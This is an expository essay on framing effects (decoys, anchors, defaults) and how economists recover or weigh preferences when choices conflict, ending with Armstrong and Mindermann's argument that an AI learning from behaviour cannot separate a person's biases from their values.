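Huber, Payne and Puto's 1982 experiments asked students to choose among products such as cars, restaurants and beers, each described by two attributes. Several of the 22 studies in *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences* follow this format. In one, 400 people in Britain considered a five-star restaurant 25 minutes away and a four-star restaurant 15 minutes away. Among the half who were simply asked to choose, 33 percent preferred the nearer restaurant when only these two were listed, and 63 percent did when the list also had a one-star restaurant 15 minutes away. If the groups were alike, about 30 in every 100 people would have switched to the nearer restaurant because of an option that almost no one would want.

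Effects this large seem to need a rather artificial list of options. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014) that decoys worked when numbers described the options, but that the effect usually disappeared when people saw pictures or experienced the products. Other researchers have also had trouble reproducing the effect. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that a decoy can work only if people notice that one option dominates it and don't already strongly prefer one of the other two options.

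This is a reasonable defence, but it limits what we can learn about welfare from the effect. A table of numbers makes it obvious that the four-star restaurant beats the one-star one, but two photographs of hotel rooms may not make it obvious which room is better. If decoys mostly move people who were undecided, many of those who switch will lose little or nothing. The effect also appears outside the laboratory, and *Why Context Influences Preferences* cites evidence of it in markets for diamonds and pork.

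### What a decoy might tell the chooser

Some economists think an extra option can give buyers useful information. Birger Wernerfelt, in *A Rational Reconstruction of the Compromise Effect* (1995), considers buyers who know how their tastes compare with other people's but not which product suits them. The tenant may know that she dislikes walking more than most people, but not how much extra rent a short walk is worth to her. If the flats on the list reflect what tenants in this town are willing to rent, the addition of a flat at $950 may lead her to conclude that people like her often pay $900.

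Emir Kamenica's *Contextual Inference in Markets* (2008) adds the firms that decide what to sell. If they know what buyers tend to want, an uninformed buyer can learn something from the range of products about what she is likely to want. But a firm that understands this may add an expensive product it hardly expects to sell, to make the others look more attractive. A sensible buyer will allow for that and learn less from the range.

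Both theories are best at explaining the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular when a new option puts it in the middle. They are less good at explaining the effect of a decoy that is simply worse, like the one-star restaurant.

Andrew Howes and colleagues deal with that case in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (2016). In their model, people can estimate only roughly how good each option is, but they can also compare options directly, and comparing an option with a decoy improves the estimate.

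A simplified version shows why. Suppose the tenant thinks the overall value of flat A is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1, and thinks the same of flat B. Her best guess for each is 1/2. She then notices that D is worse than A. If D's value comes from the same scale, her best guess for A rises to 2/3, because that is the average of the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1. She has learned nothing about B, so she should now take A.

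The inference fails if the agent picked D because it was worse than A. The tenant would then have known in advance that A would win the comparison, so she learns nothing from it. The inference also depends on her having only a rough estimate of A's value. A tenant who knows exactly how much she values rent and walking time can work out what A is worth without D.

One of the 22 studies partly tested whether people use the list to learn about the market. In it, 402 people in Britain imagined moving to an American city and were told that the average monthly rent there was either $1.50 or $3 per square foot. Among those who made a choice, adding a third flat raised the share who preferred the larger of the original two from 44 to 73 percent when rents were low, and from 45 to 84 percent when rents were high. The list therefore affected people even when they knew the average rent. But they weren't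 told how other people trade space against a longer walk, so they could still have been learning that from the third flat.

The third flat in this study had 700 square feet and was 35 minutes from work, while the flat it was meant to make more attractive had 650 square feet and was 15 minutes away. Most people would consider the third flat a worse deal, but it was larger, so unlike a usual decoy, it was not dominated by the 650-square-foot flat. Adding it also made the 650-square-foot flat the middle option for both size and distance, which is the arrangement that Wernerfelt and Kamenica explain most easily. Only the restaurant studies used strictly dominated decoys.

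### Choosing compared with naming a price

In each of these studies, half the participants named the most they would pay for each option instead of choosing. The researchers treated the option with the higher price as the preferred one and left out people who gave both the same price. The table shows the percentage who preferred the target, the option that the added one should help:

| Options, and what distinguished them | Choosing: without, then with, the added option | Naming a price: without, then with, the added option |
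|---|---|---|
| Restaurants, target closer but with fewer stars | 33, 63 | 2, 6 |
| Restaurants, target further away but with more stars | 30, 52 | 91, 92 |
| Flats, by size and commute | 51, 79 | 82, 80 |
| Flats, by date of renovation and commute | 19, 43 | 44, 39 |
| Flats, by distance to supermarket and commute | 49, 65 | 48, 57 |

In the first four rows, the added option changed people's choices but had no clear effect on their prices. The restaurant results are limited evidence of this, because almost everyone would pay more for the restaurant with more stars, which leaves few people for a decoy to sway. The renovated flats are better evidence, because opinion was fairly evenly divided and the prices still didn't move towards the target.

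The explanation in *Why Context Influences Preferences* is that people who have to name a price think about what similar things cost elsewhere. This gives them something to compare the options with besides the other options on the list. It should help only if the options differ in a way that affects market prices, as size and renovation do. Distance to the supermarket and length of commute say much less about rent, and in the last row the added flat affected prices about as much as it affected choices. (The increase in prices, from 48 to 57 percent, was only on the edge of statistical significance.)

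Prices and choices disagree even without a decoy, so prices may not be the better guide to the tenant's real preference just because they resist the decoy. With two restaurants on the list, 33 percent of people chose the nearer one, but only 2 percent would pay more to eat there. Taken literally, those answers conflict, because someone who values a dinner more at one restaurant than at the other should choose that restaurant when neither has a price attached.

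Perhaps people who name a price think harder about quality. Or they may be estimating what a restaurant of that kind usually charges rather than considering where they would like to eat. The study of the American city somewhat supports the second explanation. When the stated rent per square foot doubled, the median price people would pay for the smaller flat also doubled, from $712.50 to $1,425. The most a tenant will pay can reasonably depend on what other flats cost. But if tenants base their answers mostly on market rents, those answers can be stable without revealing much about the tenants themselves.

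A stated price is more convincing when there is another reason to think the choice was wrong. In another of the 22 studies, 604 people played for real money with two lotteries. One had a 50 percent chance of paying 50 cents, so it was worth 25 cents on average. The other had an 80 percent chance of paying $1.50 and a 20 percent chance of losing 10 cents, so it was worth $1.18 on average.

When people chose which of two lotteries to receive, 93 percent took the second, but when they received both and had to give one up, only 58 percent kept it. When people named prices, whether as buyers or as sellers, at least 90 percent priced the second lottery higher. The sellers' prices agree with the buyers' prices and choices, and with the second lottery's average value, which is over four times the first's, so the odd result is the choice of what to give up. Some people may have looked for a flaw when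 they had to reject something, and found it in the second lottery's possible loss of 10 cents. A few may have picked the lottery they wanted to keep instead of the one they wanted to give up. With such a large difference in average value, either response looks more like a mistake than a taste.

### Defaults as advice, effort and delay

A default can contain a hint from someone who knows more than the chooser. Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Stacey Finkelstein tested this in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (2006), using organ donation and retirement saving. They asked some participants to imagine setting the policy, and those who favoured organ donation were more likely to make people donors by default. Other participants, told what the default was, tended to infer that the policymakers who had set it favoured that option.

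So the hint is often there, and people notice it. A default differs from a number on a ticket, which nobody chose. If the new starter thinks the firm's pension experts set the June form to enrol people for their own good, following the default may be sensible. But the answers in these experiments were hypothetical, and they don't show how much of real employees' behaviour comes from taking advice.

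In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (2018), Joshua Blumenstock, Michael Callen and Tarek Ghani randomly assigned 949 employees of an Afghan mobile phone company to different versions of a savings account linked to their salaries. Some employees contributed by default and others had to sign up. The company also added a bonus to some employees' contributions. Default enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as a bonus of 50 cents for every dollar saved.

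If employees had stayed with the default only because they hardly cared whether they saved, a small bonus should have been enough to match the default's effect. Further experiments with the same employees pointed to two main causes, present bias and the mental effort of working out what different savings plans would mean.

In Goldin and Reck's terms, π is the share of the apparent cost of leaving the default that is real, and these causes put it between 0 and 1. Thinking through a savings plan takes real effort, which present bias exaggerates. The experimental evidence supports a mixture of effort and mistake over either alone, but it doesn't give a single value of π that another firm could use.

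Defaults may also change what people want. Employees enrolled by default developed different attitudes to saving and were more likely to choose to save after the experiment ended. This is the best evidence in these studies for something like a context-dependent taste. But the employees may only have learned that saving was easier than they expected, without their tastes changing.

### How large default effects are

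Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults, with nearly 74,000 participants, and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. The effects varied a great deal. They were larger when the default seemed to reflect its designer's recommendation, which supports the idea that defaults work partly as advice. They were also larger when people were likely to see the default as something they already had. This fits an aversion to giving things up, which could be a bias or a taste.

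Averages like this may be too high, because researchers are more likely to publish an experiment that worked. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Stephanie Mertens and colleagues, 2022) covers more than 200 studies of nudges of all kinds and reports an average effect of 0.43. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, and their correction reduced the average to 0.04.

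The title of Maier and colleagues' paper is easy to misread, because an average near zero across reminders, labels, defaults and other nudges is compatible with large effects for some of them, and the paper found that effects differed widely. Correcting for missing studies also requires an assumption about how results go missing. The Afghan experiment does not depend on such averages or corrections, because it compared randomly assigned employees directly. It found a difference of 40 points. We should doubt that a typical default has an effect that large, but it would be much harder to argue that defaults have no effect on saving.

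The dispute is about how often people follow defaults and has no direct bearing on why they do. Whether the effect is large or small, the people it influences could all be making a mistake or all be taking good advice.

### Telling the remaining explanations apart

In Ariely and colleagues' experiments, an arbitrary anchor changed the prices people named but left their rankings of wines and annoyances largely intact. Decoys had nearly the opposite effect in the restaurant and flat studies, where adding an option changed what people chose but mostly left the prices they named alone. Economists therefore cannot avoid both effects by relying only on prices or only on rankings.

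Defaults differ from anchors and decoys because they can convey real advice and take real effort to change. People often have good reasons to keep a default, so it would be a mistake to dismiss its pull just because the pull of a random number is worthless. It would also be a mistake to take a random number seriously on the strength of those reasons, so the same verdict is unlikely to be right for all three effects.

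For anchors, the main uncertainty is whether buyers mistake the number for a hint about what the item is worth or have only an imprecise value of their own. An experimenter could ask wine buyers for a price at which they would certainly buy a bottle and a price at which they would certainly refuse. A week later, half the buyers would draw a number from a bowl, and the other half would see the same numbers with no explanation. A larger effect from the unexplained numbers would suggest that buyers take them for hints. If numbers from the bowl still moved buyers' prices, but only between the two limits, imprecise values would be the better explanation. Prices outside the limits would suggest a mistake. The delay is needed because the first questions could themselves act as anchors, and a week may not be long enough.

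To test decoys, the experimenter could toss a coin in front of tenants to decide whether an extra flat will be slightly worse than flat A or slightly worse than flat B. Tenants then couldn't learn from the extra flat which of the two is better or what the agent thinks. If they still favoured whichever flat was paired with the decoy, information could not be the reason. Offering $10 off the rent of the other flat would show whether they were merely indifferent. Some tenants could see photographs and visit the flats instead of reading a table of numbers, to check that the result holds when people see flats as they normally do.

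The firm with the two pension forms could learn more by removing the possible causes one at a time. It would give new starters the January or June form at random. Some would be told that a coin had decided the default, so that it wouldn't seem like advice. Some would have a clerk do all the paperwork, and some would first answer a few questions about what the plan offers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the gap between the forms starts at 50 people in every hundred, falls to 35 with the coin, and falls to 15 when the firm adds the clerk and the questions. Advice would then account for about 15 of the 50, and effort and misunderstanding together for another 20.

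The last 15 are people like Joe at the cafeteria counter, who understand the options and follow the frame anyway. A month later, the firm could ask all the starters to choose again on a form with no default. If the January and June groups made the same choices, the default had been hiding a preference they shared. If each group kept what it already had, and would give up some money to do so, the default might have created a taste. If a $10 bonus was enough to move most of the 15 either way, they probably never had much of a preference.

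## Recovering and weighing preferences when choices conflict

Few firms will run experiments like these on their staff. Most have only records of each employee filling in one form once. An evaluator can't tell from these records who would have chosen differently on the other form. Goldin and Reck show that, under certain assumptions, the evaluator can still infer what people want on average, at least among those the frame doesn't sway.

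### Choosing against the default

Their invented example is an internet company that wants to use its customers' data for advertising. When customers have to opt in, 40 percent give permission. When they have to opt out, 65 percent do. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions, which in this case amount to the following:

- Frame separability: what a customer wants doesn't depend on which option is the default.
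- Frame exogeneity: the customers who see one default are like those who see the other. Random assignment would guarantee this.
- The consistency principle: a customer who would make the same choice under either default really prefers that choice.
- Frame monotonicity: a default only ever pulls people towards itself, so nobody gives permission only when refusing is the default.

Customers who opt in go against the default. By monotonicity, they would also give permission if that were the default, so 40 percent of customers would give it either way. Similarly, the 35 percent who opt out would refuse either way. These consistent choosers make up 75 percent of customers, and the other 25 percent follow the default. Since 40 of the 75 always give permission, the consistency principle implies that about 53 percent of consistent choosers want to give it.

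In general, let Y(0) be the share of people who choose an option when it isn't the default and Y(1) the share who choose it when it is. Then

share of consistent choosers who prefer the option = Y(0) / (Y(0) + 1 − Y(1)).

Suppose monotonicity fails, and 5 in every 100 customers do the opposite of what the default suggests. They give permission under opt-in and refuse under opt-out, so the calculation wrongly counts them in both the 40 and the 35. Without them, 35 customers always consent and 30 always refuse, which raises the share who want to consent from 53 to 54 percent. Counting contrary people this way always moves the estimate towards one half, so if there might be some, 53 percent is a minimum.

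An evaluator who thinks that people without consistent choices have no preference worth counting can consider only the people who choose consistently. Goldin and Reck give the example of a referendum in which the wording of the question sways some voters. Suppose 60 voters in 100 ignore the wording, and 42 of them are in favour. If half the ballots use each wording, the other 40 voters might split evenly, which would bring the total in favour to 62. A proposal that needed two-thirds of the vote would fail, although 70 percent of the voters with a settled view supported it.

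### What pension records reveal

Goldin and Reck applied the method to a large American health care and insurance firm that Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea had studied in 2001. Until April 1998, new employees had to sign up for the firm's pension plan. After that, the firm enrolled them automatically, with a contribution of 3 percent of pay. Under both arrangements, the firm added 50 cents to every dollar an employee put in, up to 6 percent of pay.

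Enrolment in the plan was 49.1 percent when employees had to opt in and 85.9 percent when they had to opt out. Therefore 49.1 percent would enrol either way and 14.1 percent would stay out either way, so 63.2 percent choose consistently. Of these, 77.7 percent prefer to be in the plan.

The remaining 36.8 percent follow the default, and the choice of form matters most for them. What we conclude about the whole workforce depends on what we assume about this group:

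| Assumptions | Share of all employees who prefer enrolment |
|---|---|
| All but monotonicity | 35.0 to 100 percent |
| All four | 49.1 to 85.9 percent |
| All four, and followers of the default are no keener on the plan than other employees | 49.1 to 77.7 percent |
| All four, and followers want the same as other employees | 77.7 percent |
| All four, and followers want the same as other employees of similar pay, age, sex and race | 75.0 percent |
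| All four, and people follow the default when they have little at stake | 69.2 percent |

The second row allows for all or none of the followers wanting the plan. The first row also allows for contrary employees, who could be up to 14.1 percent of the workforce. If there were that many, then even though enrolment was at least 49 percent on each form, only 35 percent of the workforce would enrol on both, and everyone else might prefer to stay out.

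The records suggest that followers' preferences differ from everyone else's, although assuming they are the same is the simplest way to get a single figure. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning under $20,000, and among consistent employees, the higher earners were about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment. Comparing followers only with similar employees lowers the estimate for the workforce to 75.0 percent.

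The last row uses a model in which people leave the default only if the gain is worth the effort. Followers are then people for whom the plan is only a little better or worse than the extra pay, so they should be more evenly divided, and the model estimates that 56.1 percent of them prefer enrolment. All three single figures favour the plan, and the spread between them is much narrower than the ranges in the first two rows.

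Every row also assumes frame separability, which Goldin and Reck defend but do not test. They find it hard to imagine that the design of an employer's form affects how much someone wants to save. They also consider whether employees took the default as advice. If so, staff whom the firm had not enrolled automatically should have moved their contributions towards the new default rate, but they didn't.

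That is reasonable evidence against advice, but it doesn't rule out a context-dependent taste. Suppose the followers really want the plan when it is the default and the pay when it isn't. Then 85.9 percent of employees want to be enrolled under one form and 49.1 percent under the other, and there is no further fact about how many want it regardless of the form. The formula would still give 77.7 percent for the consistent employees, and the other methods would each still give a figure for the followers. The Afghan savings experiment, in which default enrolment changed people's attitudes to saving, is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

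The consistency principle can fail too. If present bias makes someone refuse the plan on both forms, the method counts the refusal as a preference. In this firm, most of the consistent employees who were under 30 and earned less than $20,000 preferred to stay out of the plan. Present bias might explain this, but employees also had to stay at the firm for two years to keep its contributions. Goldin and Reck compared each group's preference for the plan with the share of the group still at the firm after two years. The two matched closely, so young and badly paid employees may have refused the plan because they expected to leave.

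### Making the default easier to resist

Another way to learn about followers is to turn some of them into consistent choosers. Suppose the internet company gives half its customers a simpler privacy page, again with invented numbers:

| | Old page | Simple page |
|---|---|---|
| Give permission under opt-in | 40% | 45% |
| Give permission under opt-out | 65% | 50% |
| Would consent either way | 40% | 45% |
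| Would refuse either way | 35% | 50% |

The simple page makes another 20 percent of customers consistent, with 5 percent consenting and 15 percent refusing. Only a quarter of this group want to share their data, compared with 53 percent of those who were already consistent. A company that assumed its followers were like its other customers would have greatly overestimated how many of them wanted to share their data.

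Goldin and Reck call something like the simple page a "decision quality instrument". An experimenter could also make people more susceptible to the frame, for example by having them memorise a ten-digit number before they choose. We can't learn from this method what the last 5 percent want, because they follow the default on either page. The method also needs an assumption much like frame separability, that the page changes how well people choose without changing what they want. A page that made customers think about privacy for the first time might change both.

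### Letting people revise their choices

Researchers can also show people their conflicting choices and ask what they want to do about them. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) did this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. Nielsen and Rehbeck count a choice as a mistake if it breaks a rule and the person would not stand by it after understanding what the rule implies.

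They first asked whether participants wanted certain rules to choose between lotteries for them. One rule was that someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A when only A and B are on offer. The tenant's switch to flat A when flat D was listed broke this rule. Participants saw coloured circles instead of actual lotteries, so they had to judge the rule in general. They had reason to answer carefully, because a rule they accepted might be used to make a choice that determined their pay.

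About 85 percent of participants accepted each of the six rules. To check that they weren't just accepting any rule they were shown, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the reverse of each rule, such as picking B from the pair after picking A from the three. Only about 10 percent accepted the reversed rules.

Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, taken from earlier experiments in which people had broken the rules. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Accepting a rule didn't appear to make people more likely to follow it.

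Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the lotteries they had chosen. They could change the lotteries, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone. There were 468 conflicts, and the results for four of the rules were:

| Rule | Changed the lotteries to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same when an unchosen option disappears | 78% | 2% | 19% |
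| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence (the rule at issue in Savage's gambles) | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | 47% | 13% | 37% |

(The rows don't add up to 100 because a few people made some other change.)

Dominance was the most popular rule at the start, with 90 percent in favour, yet participants were the least likely to correct their violations of it. They are unlikely to have preferred worse lotteries. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that dominance and independence both involve mixing the chances of different prizes, so participants may not have seen why their choices broke the rule. Participants also left more conflicts unrevised towards the end, so some may have been tired. Leaving a choice unrevised is therefore weak evidence that a participant stands by it.

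Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, avoided stating any rules. They asked 596 Cornell students to imagine investing for retirement, and showed them the same investments in different ways. In one example, two plans differed only if the student's investments did well before age 50. One plan then paid $150,000 a year in retirement, and the other had equal chances of paying $225,000 or $108,000. One screen showed each plan as a series of stages, and another gave the overall chance of each payment. Students' initial answers to pairs of screens like these conflicted about a quarter of the time.

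The students then saw the two screens together and said whether it made sense to choose the same on both. For comparison, Benjamin and colleagues also showed them pairs they had already answered consistently. The 237 students who came back for another session two to four weeks later revised 46.0 percent of the inconsistent pairs and 1.9 percent of the consistent ones. By the end of that session, inconsistencies had fallen from 22.4 to 8.4 percent of those possible, and circular preferences had fallen from 38.1 to 5.3 percent.

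One kind of inconsistency did not become less common after students had several chances to revise their choices. Some still chose differently in the decision set at age 50 when the screen also showed, in grey, investment outcomes that could have happened but hadn't. The case for a context-dependent taste looks better here, because a safe $150,000 may feel different to someone who can see that they nearly ended up with much less.

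### Is a revised choice just another choice?

A screen that shows two choices side by side is also a frame, so the evaluator needs a reason to trust the revised choice more than the original ones. The same is true of Bernheim and Rangel's choices between choices.

Both teams reply that the revised choice is better informed. Benjamin and colleagues assume that it is closer to what the person would choose after full deliberation and without errors. They accept that moving toward those conditions might not always bring a person closer to that choice, but they saw no sign of students changing direction over successive rounds.

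This reply works well when the person has missed something. A student who hadn't realised that two screens gave the same chances of the same payments can learn this by seeing them together. The reply works less well when the person learns only that their two answers differ. They can remove the conflict by changing either answer, as Savage could have, and may feel pressure to change one. The 1.9 percent figure doesn't rule out such pressure, because students whose answers already matched had no inconsistency to be embarrassed about.

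Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment with 500 people, which tested only independence and its reverse, is poor evidence that people would accept independence if they thought harder. When people's lottery choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit the rule 31 percent of the time, whether the rule was independence or its reverse. Some people seem to go along with whatever rule is on the screen. Those with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their lottery choices as to drop independence (36 against 17 percent), while those with above-average scores did each about equally often.

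The evidence on decoys is better. Participants in the laboratory corrected 78 percent of their violations of the rule about unchosen options and almost never dropped the rule. Some of these violations involved decoys. But people don't respond to every framing effect this way. Few of McKenzie and colleagues' participants changed their ratings of minced beef after seeing its two labels side by side. We can't assume new starters would revise their pension choices as often as students revise choices between lotteries.

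If the firm showed a starter both pension forms together, it should ask what they now prefer and why they changed their mind. A starter who says "I hadn't noticed that the firm pays in too" has found a mistake in their earlier thinking. One who says "I suppose I should pick one" may have formed a preference on the spot, and their earlier choices could have been acceptable at the time.

### Giving each frame a weight

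The firm may have to print a form before it has settled any of this. Naik and Reck ask what it should do if it doesn't know which choices to trust. They assume that in one frame, the normative frame, a person's choices show what is best for them. The planner then gives each frame a weight, ψ (psi), with the weights adding up to 1, and values an option x by the weighted sum

w(x) = ψ₁u₁(x) + ψ₂u₂(x) + …

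where u₁ is the utility function that fits the person's choices in frame 1, and so on. The weights can be probabilities that each frame is the normative one, or judgements about how much each should count.

If everyone who sees the choices can agree that x is better than y in every frame, the weighted sum also ranks x above y. It can also rank options that P* leaves unranked, such as spending $40 or $50 of the wine buyer's $100 on wine. If we give the two extreme tickets equal weight and use the utilities from the earlier table, $40 scores 6.86 and $50 scores 6.85. The best amount is about $43.

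The utilities have to be on the same scale, but we can't infer that scale from the buyer's choices. Multiplying every number in the high-ticket column by ten would leave the buyer's choices after a high ticket unchanged but raise the best amount to about $49. Naik and Reck suggest measuring utility in money, starting from a situation where, in every frame, the person is equally well off and an extra dollar is worth the same to them. They compare the problem of choosing a scale to the old problem of weighing one person's gains against another's, and don't claim to have solved it.

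A planner who doesn't know what the weights should be can use a worst-case rule instead. For each policy, the planner finds the lowest value it could have under any set of weights that seems plausible, then picks the policy whose lowest value is highest. If every set of weights is plausible, the planner judges each policy by the frame in which it looks worst.

### When a default is robust

The weights don't matter for some policies. For example, the employee who preferred savings plan E gained $30 from having it as the default, whether her $50 cost of leaving a default was real or a bias. Naik and Reck call a policy "globally robust" if it is best under every possible set of weights. They show that when the planner knows which option the person would pick if leaving the default were free, making that option the default is the only globally robust policy. Making her choose is just as good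 only if the planner is certain that none of the cost is real.

Usually the firm doesn't know what each employee would pick. It could set the default at its best guess, or set one so unattractive that everyone switches. Suppose its best guess is 5 percent of pay. No employee finds it worthwhile to switch, and they lose $20 on average because the rate doesn't quite suit them. If the firm made the default 50 percent of pay, everyone would switch to the rate they liked best, at an apparent cost of $50 each.

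Let ψ be the weight on the cost being real. The extreme default then costs employees 50ψ, so by the weighted sum it is better than the 5 percent default if ψ is below 0.4. The worst-case rule depends on the range of weights the firm considers plausible:

| Plausible values of ψ | Largest loss at 5% | Largest loss at 50% | Better default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 | $20 | $15 | 50% |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | $20 | $30 | 5% |
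| 0 to 1 | $20 | $50 | 5% |

Naik and Reck prove a similar result for a model in which people's ideal savings rates follow a bell curve. An extreme default can be best under the worst-case rule only if the planner is confident that a small enough share of the cost is real. If the plausible range includes weights that favour the best guess, the best guess is the better default under that rule. Neither default is globally robust, but the best guess is safer.

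That conclusion relies on treating the pull of the default as a cost of leaving. We could instead treat it as a $50 bonus for staying. Employees would make the same choices, and the weighted sum would still favour the 50 percent default when ψ was below 0.4. But the 50 percent default would now give a loss of $0 whether or not the bonus was real, because everyone leaves it and nobody gets the bonus. The 5 percent default would give a loss of $20 if the bonus was imaginary and a gain of $30 if it was real. If any weight is plausible, the worst-case rule would therefore choose the 50 percent default.

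Naik and Reck avoid this by assuming that someone who keeps the default is equally well off under both readings. This assumption makes sense if people stay to avoid paperwork, but it is harder to justify if they stay because they like keeping what they already have. The firm can therefore apply the worst-case rule without deciding how much of the default's pull is real, but it still has to know what kind of feeling the pull would be if it were real.

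### Lottery taxes and present bias

The worst-case rule sometimes favours treating a behaviour as a bias rather than a taste. Take the buyer who values a $1 lottery ticket at $2, which is $1.90 more than its average payout of 10 cents. If the government taxes tickets and returns the revenue to buyers, the tax under the weighted sum should equal the part of that $1.90 that is a bias. If the government gives a weight of one half to the view that the $1.90 reflects a taste, the tax is 95 cents. The ticket then costs $1.95, and she still buys it. If any weight between a quarter and a half is plausible, the worst case is a quarter. The tax rises to about $1.43, and she stops buying.

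If the planner gives equal weight to a present-biased person's point of view on each day, every day gets the same extra importance, so the planner compares days as someone without present bias would. Naik and Reck conclude that the planner should take this long-run view whether present bias is a mistake or a taste. The result holds only if the bias is equally strong throughout life and people have preferences about what they consumed in the past. Naik and Reck admit that the second assumption is philosophically confusing.

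### Where the weights come from

Economists have several ways of choosing weights. They can use experts' choices, assuming that frames don't affect experts and that expertise is unrelated to taste. They can ask people how much they would pay to be nudged, which is another choice between choices. Or they can infer the weights from existing policy. For example, a government that deliberately sets an unattractive default must think that the trouble of leaving it hardly matters. Naik and Reck say that all these methods need "untestable normative judgments", and offer their framework as a way to see how much these affect the choice of policy.

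The planner may not know whether a feature is a frame. Suppose the firm does become certain that the default biases the new starter's choices. If the bias is a fixed cost of leaving, as in the savings examples, the firm can ignore that cost and see which plan the starter likes better. But if the default works like an anchor and changes how much the starter seems to value each plan, the firm still has to decide which form brings out the right values.

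Perhaps neither form does. Bernheim and Sugden doubt that people like Joe at the cafeteria have a correct answer to be discovered, and assuming a normative frame means assuming that they do. Naik and Reck think this assumption is less open to the objection when the planner doesn't claim to know which frame is normative. Admitting that uncertainty keeps the planner from being too sure of the answer, but it doesn't address the doubt that there is one. For a starter with no settled view, a weight of 0.6 on the June form can only be the firm's decision about how much each choice should count, not the probability that the June choice was right, and the firm would have to defend it to the starter as a decision.

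## Why watching people cannot separate their biases from their values

The firm has one or two choices from each employee, while an AI system that learns from behaviour may have thousands from each user. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the extra data would not show which choices to trust, even if the system knew exactly what a person would do in every possible situation.

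### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives a number to each action in each situation and represents what the person values. The planner is a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, and it includes all the person's skill and biases. Together they produce a policy, which specifies what the person does in each situation. The learner sees only the policy and has to infer the reward function and the planner from it.

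For the new starter, the situations are the two pension forms, and the policy is to take the pay in January and the plan in June. A planner and a reward function fit this policy if the planner produces it when given that reward function.

Any reward function can fit a person's behaviour if we pair it with the right planner. Suppose someone claims that the starter's only goal is to be poor. We can pair that goal with a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces "pay in January, plan in June". This matches the starter's behaviour, and the same planner would match it with any other goal. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial, but it is complete. Until we restrict the planner, behaviour doesn't rule out any account of what the person wants.

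Reward learning also has milder ambiguities. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes another that remains even when the learner knows the planner. A penalty for leaving a situation can cancel a bonus for entering it, so an observer can't tell from behaviour whether either exists. Watching people in more environments resolves some ambiguities of this kind. It may not help when the planner is unknown, because a planner can be defined to do whatever the person does in the new environments too.

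### Five explanations of the same choices

Each row of this table pairs a planner with a reward function that fits the starter's choices. The last two columns show what a machine would pick if it filled in the form for the starter and tried to maximize that reward.

| Planner | Reward function | Machine's pick in January | Machine's pick in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and does what the starter did | 0 for everything | Either | Either |
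| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for what the starter did, 0 for the alternative | Pay | Plan |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for what the starter did, 0 for the alternative | Plan | Pay |
| Adds 2 to the default, then takes the highest | Plan 5, pay 6 | Pay | Pay |
| Takes the action with the highest reward | Plan 5, pay 6, and 2 more for the default | Pay | Plan |

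Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs degenerate. In the first, the starter wants nothing. In the second, they want only to do exactly what they do. The third reverses every sign in the second, so the starter always deliberately does what they want least. The last two pairs are the economists' two readings, with V in the planner if it is a bias and in the reward function if it is a taste.

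A machine that can't exclude any reward function risks a large loss. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1, and the starter's reward is 1 for either the plan or the pay and −1 for the other. Picking the wrong one loses 2. Tossing a coin loses 1 on average whichever is right, and no method can guarantee a smaller average loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version from Tom Everitt and colleagues. Regret here is the best reward the machine could have obtained minus the reward it did obtain. Whatever the machine does, some reward function gives it at least half the largest possible regret. This is because its regret under any reward function and its regret under the exact opposite function always add up to the gap between the best and worst outcomes, so at least one of the two must be half the gap or more.

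### Why simpler explanations don't help

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest possible, even though they look contrived. A program for the starter's policy needs only a line or two more to produce any of the three pairs. And no pair that fits can have a much shorter program than the policy itself, because running the planner on the reward function produces the policy.

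Reversing the signs in any sensible account of a person also gives another account of almost the same length, in which the person wants the opposite and is perfectly bad at getting it. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem, at least if planners can read the code of the reward function.

Program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the correct pair and every other pair takes many pages. Choosing the simplest pair would then give the right answer, but only because the designer already knew it. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their result to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing a sign. They call these languages reasonable but acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language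 reasonable in general.

They also argue that a sensible pair would be longer than the degenerate ones, since it has to specify, for instance, how far an anchor moves each person's price for wine and for chocolate. This part is a conjecture and is less convincing. A sensible pair does contain more information than a list of the person's actions, but it could still be the shortest way to generate those actions. The laws of physics also cover events that never happened, yet they may be much shorter than a list of the events that did.

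Even if the conjecture is wrong and simplicity does exclude the degenerate pairs, we would still have to choose between the last two rows of the table. Both use the numbers 5, 6 and 2, and their programs differ only in whether they add the 2 in the planner or in the reward function. One program might be a few characters shorter, but that would be an odd basis for deciding whether the starter had made a mistake.

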